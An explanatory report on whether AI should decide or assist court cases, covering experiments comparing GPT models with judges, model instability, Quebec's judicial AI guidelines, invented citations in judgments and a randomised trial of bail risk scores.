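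The appeal concerned a senior commander who had supplied an army that committed atrocities in the former Yugoslavia. The judges had to decide whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes without having specifically directed his help towards them. They received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

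The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, but the precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the project began, decided the appeal 100 times, 25 times in each version. Precedent clearly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time.

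Precedent influenced GPT-4o's decisions but did not determine them, so "followed precedent" overstates the result. GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent supported conviction, but the published figures imply that it also upheld about 76% when the precedent pointed to reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding convictions, since most real appeals fail. GPT-4o also had to work from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because they were too long for it to read in full. Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, and 12 of the 14 further versions decided more like the law students in a follow-up experiment than like judges.

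Posner and Saran's later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann (2024) had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a friend's car, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The accident happens in one of these states, but both people live in the other. The passenger sues in a third state, whose law determines whether the judge should apply Kansas or Nebraska law.

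In half of the versions, the third state is Wyoming, which has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In the other half, it is South Dakota, where the judge follows an open standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied which state the accident happened in and whether the passenger or the driver deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

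| Share choosing the answer that the experiment counted as correct | Wyoming rule | South Dakota standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The reported 100% and 52% are therefore accurate, but the judges' overall score depends heavily on how many judges got each version, and almost four fifths got the South Dakota standard. If the two groups had been the same size, the same rates would average about 61%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5, so the judges' response to sympathy in the war crimes case may be less general than it seemed.

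GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, chose the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of what the governing law required. It was therefore right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have missed these errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, and the other models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors that would probably also score perfectly on this case, so harder cases would be more informative.

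GPT-5 might also have scored well because the experiment was in its training data. To check, Posner and Saran gave it the materials and asked where they came from. It did not identify the source, and several times it confidently credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

### Mistakes or good judging

These results are a win for AI only if the experiments' answers were correct. Formalists, who think judges should decide by the legal rule or precedent alone, would mostly accept that they were, but legal realists would not. Realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and the likely consequences, and many think this is often good because a rule applied without exceptions will sometimes produce an absurd or cruel result.

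Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures in the accident case were errors. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and the commentary says only that the shared home state is "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Klerman and Spamann reply that South Dakota's courts have in practice turned the standard into a rule favoring the shared home state, and both South Dakota precedents in the file support that reading.

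The judges' score depends heavily on whether their departures under the South Dakota standard count as errors. If every decision under that standard was legally acceptable, only the three departures under Wyoming's rule were errors, and the judges were right in 58 of 61 cases, or 95%. But their written reasons suggest that 95% is too generous. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, because the driver had moved, but the legally relevant fact is where they lived when the accident happened. This is a plain mistake that can't be defended on legal realist grounds. Counting those 14 and the three Wyoming departures as errors gives the judges 44 out of 61, or 72%, which seems fairer than 52% but is still well below GPT-5's score.

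(GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions on the South Dakota version, so this is an error that a judge and her assistant could easily share.)

The judges may have had moral reasons for some of the other departures. They applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although it applied in 46% under the designated answers. Under the Wyoming rule, two judges openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap. The sample is too small to establish that judges dislike caps, but such a dislike would not be surprising, since supreme courts in 14 states have struck down caps on this kind of damages. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down that state's cap in 2019, soon after the experiment, so a realist could say that the judges who avoided it anticipated the change in the law.

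A formalist can answer that the Kansas court gave its reasons in public, where lawyers could criticise them and legislators could respond. Most of the judges in the experiments did not do this. In the war crimes case, sympathy influenced their votes, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Even if departing from precedent was wise in that case, an appeal court cannot review a reason that the judge leaves out.

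The precedent in the war crimes case was only persuasive, so the judges were free to reject it. Posner and Saran add that remorse might bear on what the defendant had intended, so his character may have been somewhat relevant. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o and the judges decided differently more clearly than it shows which of them decided well.

Posner and Saran argue against preferring GPT-4o mainly because it decided like the law students. If its formalism makes it a better judge than the professionals, the students must be better judges too, which hardly anybody believes. The argument has some force but probably proves less than they suggest. Students might be better than judges at applying a precedent they have just read, and much worse at assessing a witness or managing a hearing. A court considering AI for one narrow task needs to know who does that task best. The comparison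 also comes only from the war crimes case, since no students took part in the other experiment.

The same dispute affects the bail simulation. New York law made flight risk the only legitimate ground, but Posner and Saran note that many judges also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. A formalist would say the algorithm did better partly because it predicted only flight risk, as the law required, while a realist would say the judges were softening a statute that left out something important. Most states require judges to consider several factors, so even a formalist would not treat a flight-risk score alone as a complete decision there.

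Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o less formalistic. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. Asked to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons for the existing rule. They suspect that models learn how judges decide from textbooks and published opinions, which present judges as only applying the law. If they are right, a court could not simply instruct a model to show mercy when a rule works badly. The court would have to write the exceptions into the rules or send those cases to a person.

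### What the test cases leave out

Both experiments left out much of a judge's work. The facts came in a finished document, the lawyers had reduced the dispute to one legal question, and the file contained the relevant authorities. GPT-5 never had to decide whether a witness was lying or notice that both lawyers had missed a statute. The judges had about an hour for the war crimes appeal and 50 minutes for the accident case, with no clerks or colleagues to consult. With more time, they might have noticed that the driver had moved after the accident.

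GPT-5's 200 decisions are repeated answers from one model, so they are much less informative than decisions by 200 different judges. They show that the model is consistent on these eight versions of one case, but not how often it would be right across the thousands of different cases that reach a court.

Posner and Saran had good reasons to use invented cases. The correct answer in a real case is often uncertain, and a model may have read the published opinion during training. Most lawsuits also end without an opinion, so those with published opinions are an unusual sample. The easiest real cases to test are those a court decides on paper, and the Los Angeles researchers could measure how accurately their assistant decides real debt cases alone.

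### How stable the answers are

An AI judge should give the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, tested 16 commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, using more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that the answers were inconsistent over time and shifted when she added irrelevant information. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found that language models' legal interpretations are unstable and differ from human judgments.

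AI models can give different answers to the same question, as Birss warned. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), who asked three models, including GPT-4o, which side should win in a set of hypothetical disputes. Some of the models were inconsistent on up to half of the questions, even with the setting for random variation at zero.

These findings seem to contradict GPT-5's 200 matching decisions, which stayed the same when Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions. The difference may be partly because GPT-5 is newer, and partly because it had full briefs and precedents that pointed fairly clearly to one answer. A bare question about whether a tomato is a vegetable gives a model much less information. If this difference in tasks matters, models are most stable in cases where the briefs and precedents nearly determine the answer, which are also the cases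 that advocates of AI decisions would give it first.

A court could prevent changes over time by keeping one version of a model and refusing updates. It would have more trouble keeping irrelevant remarks from affecting decisions, because the parties write much of what the model reads. Lawyers would have an incentive to search for phrases that help their clients, perhaps by running thousands of drafts through the same model. Volokh foresaw this problem and treats such glitches, along with hacking, as the main practical concern about AI judges. Lawyers exploit human judges' weaknesses too, but a trick that works on one judge may fail on the next. If a whole court system used one model, the trick would work in every court until somebody noticed.

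Chen suggests a more modest way to use several models together. If they all give the same answer under different wordings, the text may have a clear ordinary meaning. A court could let AI decide only the cases where the models agree and send the rest to a judge. This would not catch mistakes that the models share.

Stable models can also disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract. In each case, a more profitable deal had come along and the other party could receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. This was advice to a party, not a judgment, but the result suggests that a court choosing between models would also be choosing between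 views of contract law.

Human judges also disagree about such things, and litigants cannot choose their judge. A single model would at least apply the same approach to everyone, and people could test it before the court adopted it. But choosing the model would then matter far more than appointing any one trial judge, and somebody would have to be accountable for that choice.

### Starting with small disputes

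Volokh would begin with arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, then approve an AI arbitrator only if it reached those results. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven platform, and Posner said in his lecture that AI may become more common in private disputes before it does in courts.

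Posner and Saran can also imagine AI deciding some low-stakes court disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges available to review the results. A judge would then have the last word, but only in cases that somebody contests. If the reviewing judges override the AI as poorly as most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did, they will undo correct decisions along with wrong ones. Another risk is that nobody asks for review, which is likely in debt cases like those in Los Angeles, where few defendants even respond to the lawsuit. A court that let AI decide such cases would therefore need to check a random sample of the AI's decisions, including uncontested ones.

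## The case for keeping AI out of judicial reasoning

Some judges and scholars think AI should have no part in judicial reasoning. In their view it may help with clerical work, but the judge has to weigh the evidence, apply the law and write the reasons herself. This is stricter than the policy in England and Wales, where Birss asks Copilot to check his finished judgments for inconsistencies. Quebec's courts now advise their judges against using AI that way.

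Supporters of keeping AI out of judicial reasoning make four main arguments: a court owes the parties a decision by an accountable person, writing the reasons for a decision is part of reaching it, checking AI output may take as much time as the AI saves, and reliance on software may stop the law from developing. The accountability argument does not depend on how accurate assisted judges are. The other three are mostly predictions that experiments can test, although measuring accuracy alone would not settle all of them.

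### What Quebec's courts advise

On August 31, 2026, the chief judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts signed non-binding guidelines, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess credibility, determine the outcome or draft any of the reasoning in a judgment. Judges may cautiously use it to correct or translate other texts they have written, arrange facts they have already identified into a chronology, summarise a document or testimony, or find information in a given document. They must check every result against the original source.

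The guidelines separate two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection reports what somebody said or wrote, and in what order. Normative selection decides what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that. The two are hard to separate in practice because every summary leaves something out. If a tenant testifies for an hour and mentions once that the landlord saw the stain before she moved in, she could lose the case because a summary omits that remark, even if everything in the summary is accurate.

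The confidentiality advice restricts judges even more. Under it, they should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information. According to an optional checklist in the annex, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories, so a judge who follows the advice can use AI for hardly anything in a case she is still deciding. The restriction exists partly because the courts have no approved, secure tool. It could loosen if they get one, but the advice against AI reasoning would presumably remain.

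From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges of the Superior Court of Québec, about 11% of its bench, tested AI agents in their work, according to the court's *Evaluation Report, Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The pilot covered research, translation and draft judgments, but not decision-making (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). Several judges were already using such tools on their own, without oversight, according to the court's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026).

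That history lends some support to lawyer Dmitry Shniger's complaint, in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), that the guidelines list prohibitions without showing judges how to use AI properly. The annex comes closest to a working method. It lists questions about whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that analysis, and avoided using AI text as the starting point for her reasons.

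### Invented cases in judges' own decisions

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that do not exist. The report helped create a sense of urgency among the judges preparing the guidelines, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* adds that the Superior Court judgment ordered the defendants in a commercial fraud case to pay more than $120 million. They have appealed, alleging that the judgment relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

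A month later, the same court annulled an arbitrator's award because invented authorities were central to his reasoning (BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026).

The most detailed record comes from *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa in Johannesburg. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the court, ordered that the children stay at the private school while he pursued an appeal. Shortly before three judges reviewed that order, the father's lawyers pointed out 11 discrepancies in the judgment. Most were wrong citations for real cases or quotations that combined text from different cases. A careless person could make some of these mistakes without AI, but the judgment also cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five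 paragraphs. Both sides agreed that the mother's lawyer had not supplied it.

One of the three judges, Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain. Her two colleagues declined to discuss AI, and all three upheld the order.

Similar errors have reached other tribunals. In August 2026 a South African labour commissioner relied on a judgment that did not exist when he let six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Labour Court later held that his ruling had no legal effect, but on the separate ground that the Post Office was in business rescue, which barred the claims (Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*). Two US federal judges have confirmed that AI contributed to errors in their own decisions. In letters that Senator Chuck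 Grassley released in October 2025, Julien Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Henry Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. Both judges withdrew their decisions.

There seems to be no reliable count of such cases. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters, but that is not a count of judges' decisions. Judges' errors may also be harder to catch. Opposing lawyers check each other's citations before the judge rules, but Opperman points out that nobody does the same for the judge.

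These cases are strong evidence against using unchecked AI output, but the English policy already forbids that. They support a complete ban on AI reasoning only if judges who promise to check often fail to do so. The Johannesburg court's training had warned acting judges not to rely on AI for citations, so if the acting judge did use it, the warning was not enough. Experiments on automation bias, people's tendency to accept automated output too readily, test the same weakness under controlled conditions.

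### A decision by an accountable person

Section 34 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. Opperman would have found a breach of this right if she could have concluded that a machine had really made the decision. She then reconsidered the order using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge. On her view, a court can wrong a party even when it reaches the correct outcome, so proof that assisted judges are more accurate would not answer this argument.

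The Quebec arbitration ruling rests on a similar principle, "he who decides must hear", which Sookman (2026) traces to the right to a hearing. Persuading the arbitrator doesn't help a party if something else decides the case.

Judges disagree about what should happen after a breach. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court set aside a company tribunal's decision because of invented precedents. It held that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the invented material affected the result. In the school case, the Johannesburg judges left the order standing, and even the father's lawyers accepted that it was valid. A rule like India's gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it would have left the two children in that case uncertain where they would finish the year.

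The argument is strongest against AI deciding cases alone. Its implications are less clear for a judge who consults AI and then decides for herself. Opperman lists research assistance, editing and drafting support among the uses that courts in four countries seem to accept, provided the judge verifies the output. Opperman's judgment therefore supports letting AI assist a judge but not replace one, which is a looser limit than Quebec's.

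*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues on philosophical grounds that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would reach it through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not through the reasons that justify it. Volokh would reply that only the quality of the opinion matters. A simpler reply for an assisted judge is that she makes the reasons her own if she understands and accepts them, but this holds only if she would have rejected bad reasons.

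A human judge's accountability can also be weaker than it sounds. Much of Opperman's judgment deals with who could discipline the acting judge. The constitution's removal procedure covers only permanent judges. An acting judge who commits misconduct is usually just not reappointed, which imposes no penalty and puts no finding on record. Opperman decided to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, because an acting judge remains a practising lawyer while serving.

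The Nation (2026) objects that nobody can examine a proprietary system's reasoning on appeal, and that its owner could change it in secret. The difficulty of examining reasoning partly applies to people too, as the war crimes experiment showed when judges did not mention sympathy. The risk of secret changes seems more serious, because a company cannot suddenly change how a judge reasons.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, puts more weight on empathy. He accepts that AI can be invaluable for managing large amounts of material, especially in complex fraud cases, but argues that judging cannot be reduced to logic because "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. A formalist would see the war crimes experiment as a reason to distrust such responses.

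Sumption also thinks that people will be less willing to accept losing a case if the decision seems to come from a machine. Researchers could test this prediction, unlike the claim that people have a right to a human decision. They could give losing parties the same reasons, tell some that a judge wrote them alone and others that the judge used AI, and measure how fair each group thought the decision was. Any difference might shrink as people got used to AI, or grow after another case like the one in Quebec.

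### Writing reasons and the law clerk comparison

A judge who is inclined to rule for a landlord may find, when she tries to explain why, that the evidence does not support him. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either side, so she might sign its draft without noticing the problem. South Africa's Constitutional Court, quoted by Opperman, describes giving reasons as a discipline that "curbs arbitrary judicial decisions". Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce and often less deliberative.

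The experiments with federal judges show that writing is not always much of a safeguard. In the accident case, 14 judges wrote down their mistake about where the two people lived and still did not notice it, though more time might have helped.

In a direct test, judges would read a case and record a provisional decision. Half of them, chosen at random, would then write their own reasons, and the other half would edit an AI draft that supported their decision. If writing helps judges think, those who started with the wrong answer should change their minds more often when they write for themselves. A useful third group would receive AI drafts for both outcomes, because seeing the best case for the other side might help a judge more than writing alone does. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* suggests that AI could help officials give clearer and better justified reasons, but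 warns that a lazy official might let it make the decision.

Critics of the argument from writing usually reply that many judges already leave the first draft to a law clerk, a junior lawyer who works for them. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) describes working as an arbitrator's assistant in South Africa in 1999. He drafted an award based on the arbitrator's views, and the arbitrator then restructured and edited it. When the losing company found out, it asked the courts to set the award aside. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role. It held that the test was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

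Williams reports that an advisory committee of the New York courts takes the same approach to AI, under which a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment.

The comparison shows that a decision can belong to a judge even if someone else wrote the first draft, but not that AI drafts are as safe as a clerk's. In Milo's case the arbitrator had formed his views before the drafting began, whereas a judge can ask a language model for a draft before she has formed any view. A judge can also ask her clerk why a precedent is in the draft and find out whether the clerk has read it. A model can answer the same question fluently, but its answer may not be a reliable account of how the precedent got there.

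A ban on AI that covers only judges would miss its use by law clerks. A judge who never uses a chatbot may still be editing text that one wrote, as the errors in the two American courts show. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts reported having rules for how clerks may use AI.

### When checking costs as much as it saves

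*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that any time lawyers save with AI creates a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). His paper concerns lawyers, but Quebec's guidelines give judges the same warning.

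If u is the time a task takes unaided, g the time it takes to get the AI's output, and v the time it takes to check and correct it, AI saves time only when

g + v < u.

The size of v depends on the kind of error the judge is looking for. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. A judge can find errors of commission by checking what is on the page, but she has to redo the work to find omissions because nothing on the page points to them.

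In a hypothetical example, a judge needs four hours to read a file and two hours to write a summary. An AI tool produces a summary almost immediately, with 40 statements that each take three minutes to verify. Checking them all takes two hours, which saves her four. But to make sure that nothing important is missing, she also has to spend four hours reading the file, which cancels the saving. If she was going to read the whole file anyway, the tool saves time only if checking its summary takes less than the two hours she would spend writing her own.

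Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) disputes the argument. It points out that lawyers already check their juniors' work, that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing, and that Yuvaraj has no data showing that AI research takes longer to verify than other research. A reader replied in the comments that looking for an invented case can take a long time because there is nothing to find. That seems a fair point about general chatbots, but citation-checking software already makes this check fairly quick. The paradox is more convincing for summaries and open-ended research, where omissions matter most, than for correcting the grammar of a letter.

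A trial of the tool can measure what the two sides dispute, but it would have to record both the time spent checking and the errors that remain. If assisted judges were faster and at least as accurate, the paradox would be wrong for that task. If they were more accurate but no faster, the paradox would be right about time, but a court might still want the tool. Sumption thinks ministers who hope for large gains may be "disappointed".

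### Whether AI could freeze the law

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warns of "technological-legal lock-in". A language model learns from past decisions and tends to suggest similar ones. If judges adopt its suggestions, their decisions become training data for the next model, and judges consider unusual arguments less and less. This matters most in common law countries such as England and the United States, where judges develop the law as they decide cases. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) bases its case against automating judges on this role.

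For example, before the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap on damages in 2019, the Kansas decisions used to train a model would have included many that applied the cap. If a judge had asked the model whether a challenge could succeed, the answer would probably have been discouraging, and it would have been a reasonable summary of the law at the time. The war crimes experiment gives some support to the worry that AI could discourage legal change, since GPT-4o defended the existing rule even when the researchers asked it to decide as a legal realist.

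On the other hand, judges have habits too, and many copy the same paragraphs from one judgment to the next. A model could suggest a forgotten precedent or a new argument if the judge asked for one. Re expects AI to make judicial writing more diverse. But that would not necessarily make the law itself more varied, and one company's update could shift many judges' decisions at once without any court choosing the change.

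Accuracy trials cannot settle whether AI would lock in existing law, because they mark answers against the law as it stands. A judge who always followed the existing rule would get a perfect score, even in the year before a higher court abandoned it. A better test would be to introduce an AI assistant in some courts several years before others, then compare how often judges in each group accept new arguments, depart from old precedents and cite rarely cited cases. Lock-in would appear slowly, if at all, and by then the comparison courts would probably be using AI too.

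## Whether risk scores improve bail and sentencing decisions

Courts began using risk scores decades before language models, so researchers know more about how the scores affect judges' decisions. The best test so far is the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not significantly improve their bail decisions. Studies of sentencing in Virginia, laboratory experiments and before-and-after comparisons in other courts mostly suggest small effects too, though several of these studies are weak evidence.

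### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA is simple enough to calculate by hand. It adds up points for the person's age and eight details of the current charge and criminal history. More than 25 states use it, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for new crime | Points for new violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
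| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor or felony conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 if both kinds | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | 0 | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 if more than once | 1, or 2 if more than once | 0 |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
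| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The points in the first two columns convert to scores from 1 to 6. The last column produces only a yes-or-no flag, which appears once the total reaches four points.

For example, a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. He would get 4 points for risk of missing court, which convert to a score of 4, and 7 points for risk of a new crime, which convert to a score of 5. His 2 points for risk of violence would be too few for a flag, but if the arrest were for assault, he would have 4 points and a flag. If he were 23, his new-crime score would be 4. A steady job or a sick child at home would not change any of these results.

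Each county then needs a rule for turning the scores into a recommendation. Dane County used a grid with three possible results: release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one. The researchers treat the last two as one. The grid reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, so another county could use the same scores and recommend release more often. The trial therefore tested the county's cut-offs as well as the scores.

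At the hearing, the judge also has a police officer's affidavit about the arrest, and a defense lawyer may describe the defendant's family or job.

### How the Dane County trial worked

From mid-2017 to 2019, a computer system calculated the PSA for every case and chose at random, with even odds, whether the judge would receive it. The same judge decided both groups of cases, so a difference between the groups cannot come from one having a stricter judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, 943 without the PSA and 948 with it. Of the people arrested, 79% were men and 47% were non-white. About 25% went on to commit new crimes, 18% missed a court date and 5% committed new violent crimes.

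The researchers used only first arrests to reduce the chance that one case would affect the decision in another. Some influence could remain, because a judge who reads hundreds of PSA reports may start to weigh missed court dates as the PSA does, even in cases without a report. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide part of the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence that earlier cases did not affect later decisions in this way.

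The main analysis counts a decision as correct if the judge released someone who would commit no new crime on simple release, or set cash bail for someone who would. As in the invented trial of 200 people, random assignment shows how much the PSA changed the number of unnecessary bail decisions, but not the total in each group.

Only the cases where the PSA and the judge disagreed affect the comparison between the PSA alone and the judge, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. In the group where the judge did not see the PSA, the missing outcomes that matter are those of the 89 people for whom she set bail and the PSA recommended release.

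The group with the PSA helps to fill this gap. The judge set bail against a release recommendation in 7.4% of cases when she saw the PSA and 9.4% when she did not. The group with the PSA therefore includes released people similar to some of the 89, and the records of their behaviour narrow the range of possible results for the PSA alone.

### What changed when the judge saw the score

The PSA had a small but clear influence on decisions.

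| | Judge had not seen the PSA | Judge had seen the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA recommended bail, judge released | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended release, judge set bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases when she had not seen it and 75.5% when she had, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that she went against the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure matches the group in which she had not seen it, so these were not overrides. When she had seen it, she overrode it in 24.5% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but the figure in the trial's table is 75.5%.

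When the judge overrode a recommendation, she was usually more lenient than it was. She rejected 48% of the cash bail recommendations she saw, but only 11% of the release recommendations. Her overall bail rate was nearly the same without the PSA (25.2%) as with it (25.6%), so seeing the PSA seems to have changed which defendants faced bail more than how many did.

The exact error differences come from Shin's page *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which reproduces the analysis. In the table, a positive number means the first arrangement made more errors per 100 cases than the second.

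| Comparison | Unnecessary bail | Release followed by new crime | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with PSA, compared with judge alone | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
| PSA alone, compared with judge alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| PSA alone, compared with judge with PSA | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The brackets in the first row are 95% confidence intervals. The ranges in the other two rows come from the missing outcomes, and including sampling error would widen them.

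The first row contains no significant difference, so the trial found no augmentation, but it did not rule out an effect. If anything, the estimates lean towards harm. The interval for all errors runs from about three fewer errors per 100 cases to eleven more, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect or a fairly serious harm all remain possible.

Both kinds of error rose together because the judge's bail rate stayed almost the same. At a fixed bail rate, if she sets bail for one more person who would have behaved, she must release one more person who would not. A stricter judge usually makes more of the first error and fewer of the second. Both estimated increases are small enough to be due to chance.

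Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the judge corrected the PSA's mistakes when she overrode its recommendations. They found no significant evidence that she did, either in cases where the PSA recommended bail or in cases where it recommended release.

These interim results cover around 40% of the cases in the trial, and Shin adds that the data include only half of the planned follow-up period and serve to illustrate the method. The analysis also leaves out the judge's other decisions at the hearing, such as ordering monitoring or drug testing, or telling the defendant to stay away from a particular person. If a high score led her to add monitoring for someone she would have released anyway, the PSA might have done some good that would not show up in this analysis as a change in her decision.

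### The score without the judge

The PSA alone would have set cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge set it for about 25%. This extra strictness would have led to an estimated 7 to 13 more unnecessary bail decisions per 100 cases. It is unclear whether the strictness would have prevented crime by released people, because the change in wrongful releases could be anything from four fewer to two more per 100. The PSA's estimated overall error rate was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

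Whether the judge was better therefore depends partly on how bad unnecessary bail is. Suppose it is w times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Even if the missing outcomes are as favorable to the PSA as possible, the estimates favor the judge when w is above about 0.6. But after allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was better only when w was at least 1.78. The PSA alone was not significantly better at any value of w they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

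The threshold was similar, at 1.63, when the outcome was missed court dates. For new violent crime it was only 0.35, and the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher. This last result is weaker evidence against the PSA than it seems, because only 5% of people committed a new violent crime. Almost every decision to set bail therefore counts as an error by that measure, which gives the stricter decision-maker a higher error rate.

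The county's grid may also explain much of the PSA's poor result. When Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could beat New York's judges, they compared the two at the same release rate. In Dane County, the PSA was stricter than the judge, so the comparison reflects both how well the scores rank people by risk and how much risk the county will accept. A fairer test of the ranking would be to relax the grid until it recommended bail for about 25% of people, and then count the errors again.

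Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, described the facts that go into the PSA, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It would have set unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did, overall and in every group by race and sex. Its rate of wrongful releases generally did not differ significantly from the judge's.

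This test was hard for the model and would be easy to improve. Llama 3 was prompted to set bail if the risks were "too high", without a definition of that phrase, and was given neither the affidavit nor anything from the hearing. Unlike a score fitted to past outcomes, it also had no records of how earlier defendants had behaved. Much stronger models have since appeared. The result is a good reason not to hand bail decisions to a chatbot with a short prompt, but weak evidence about what a current model could do with the whole file.

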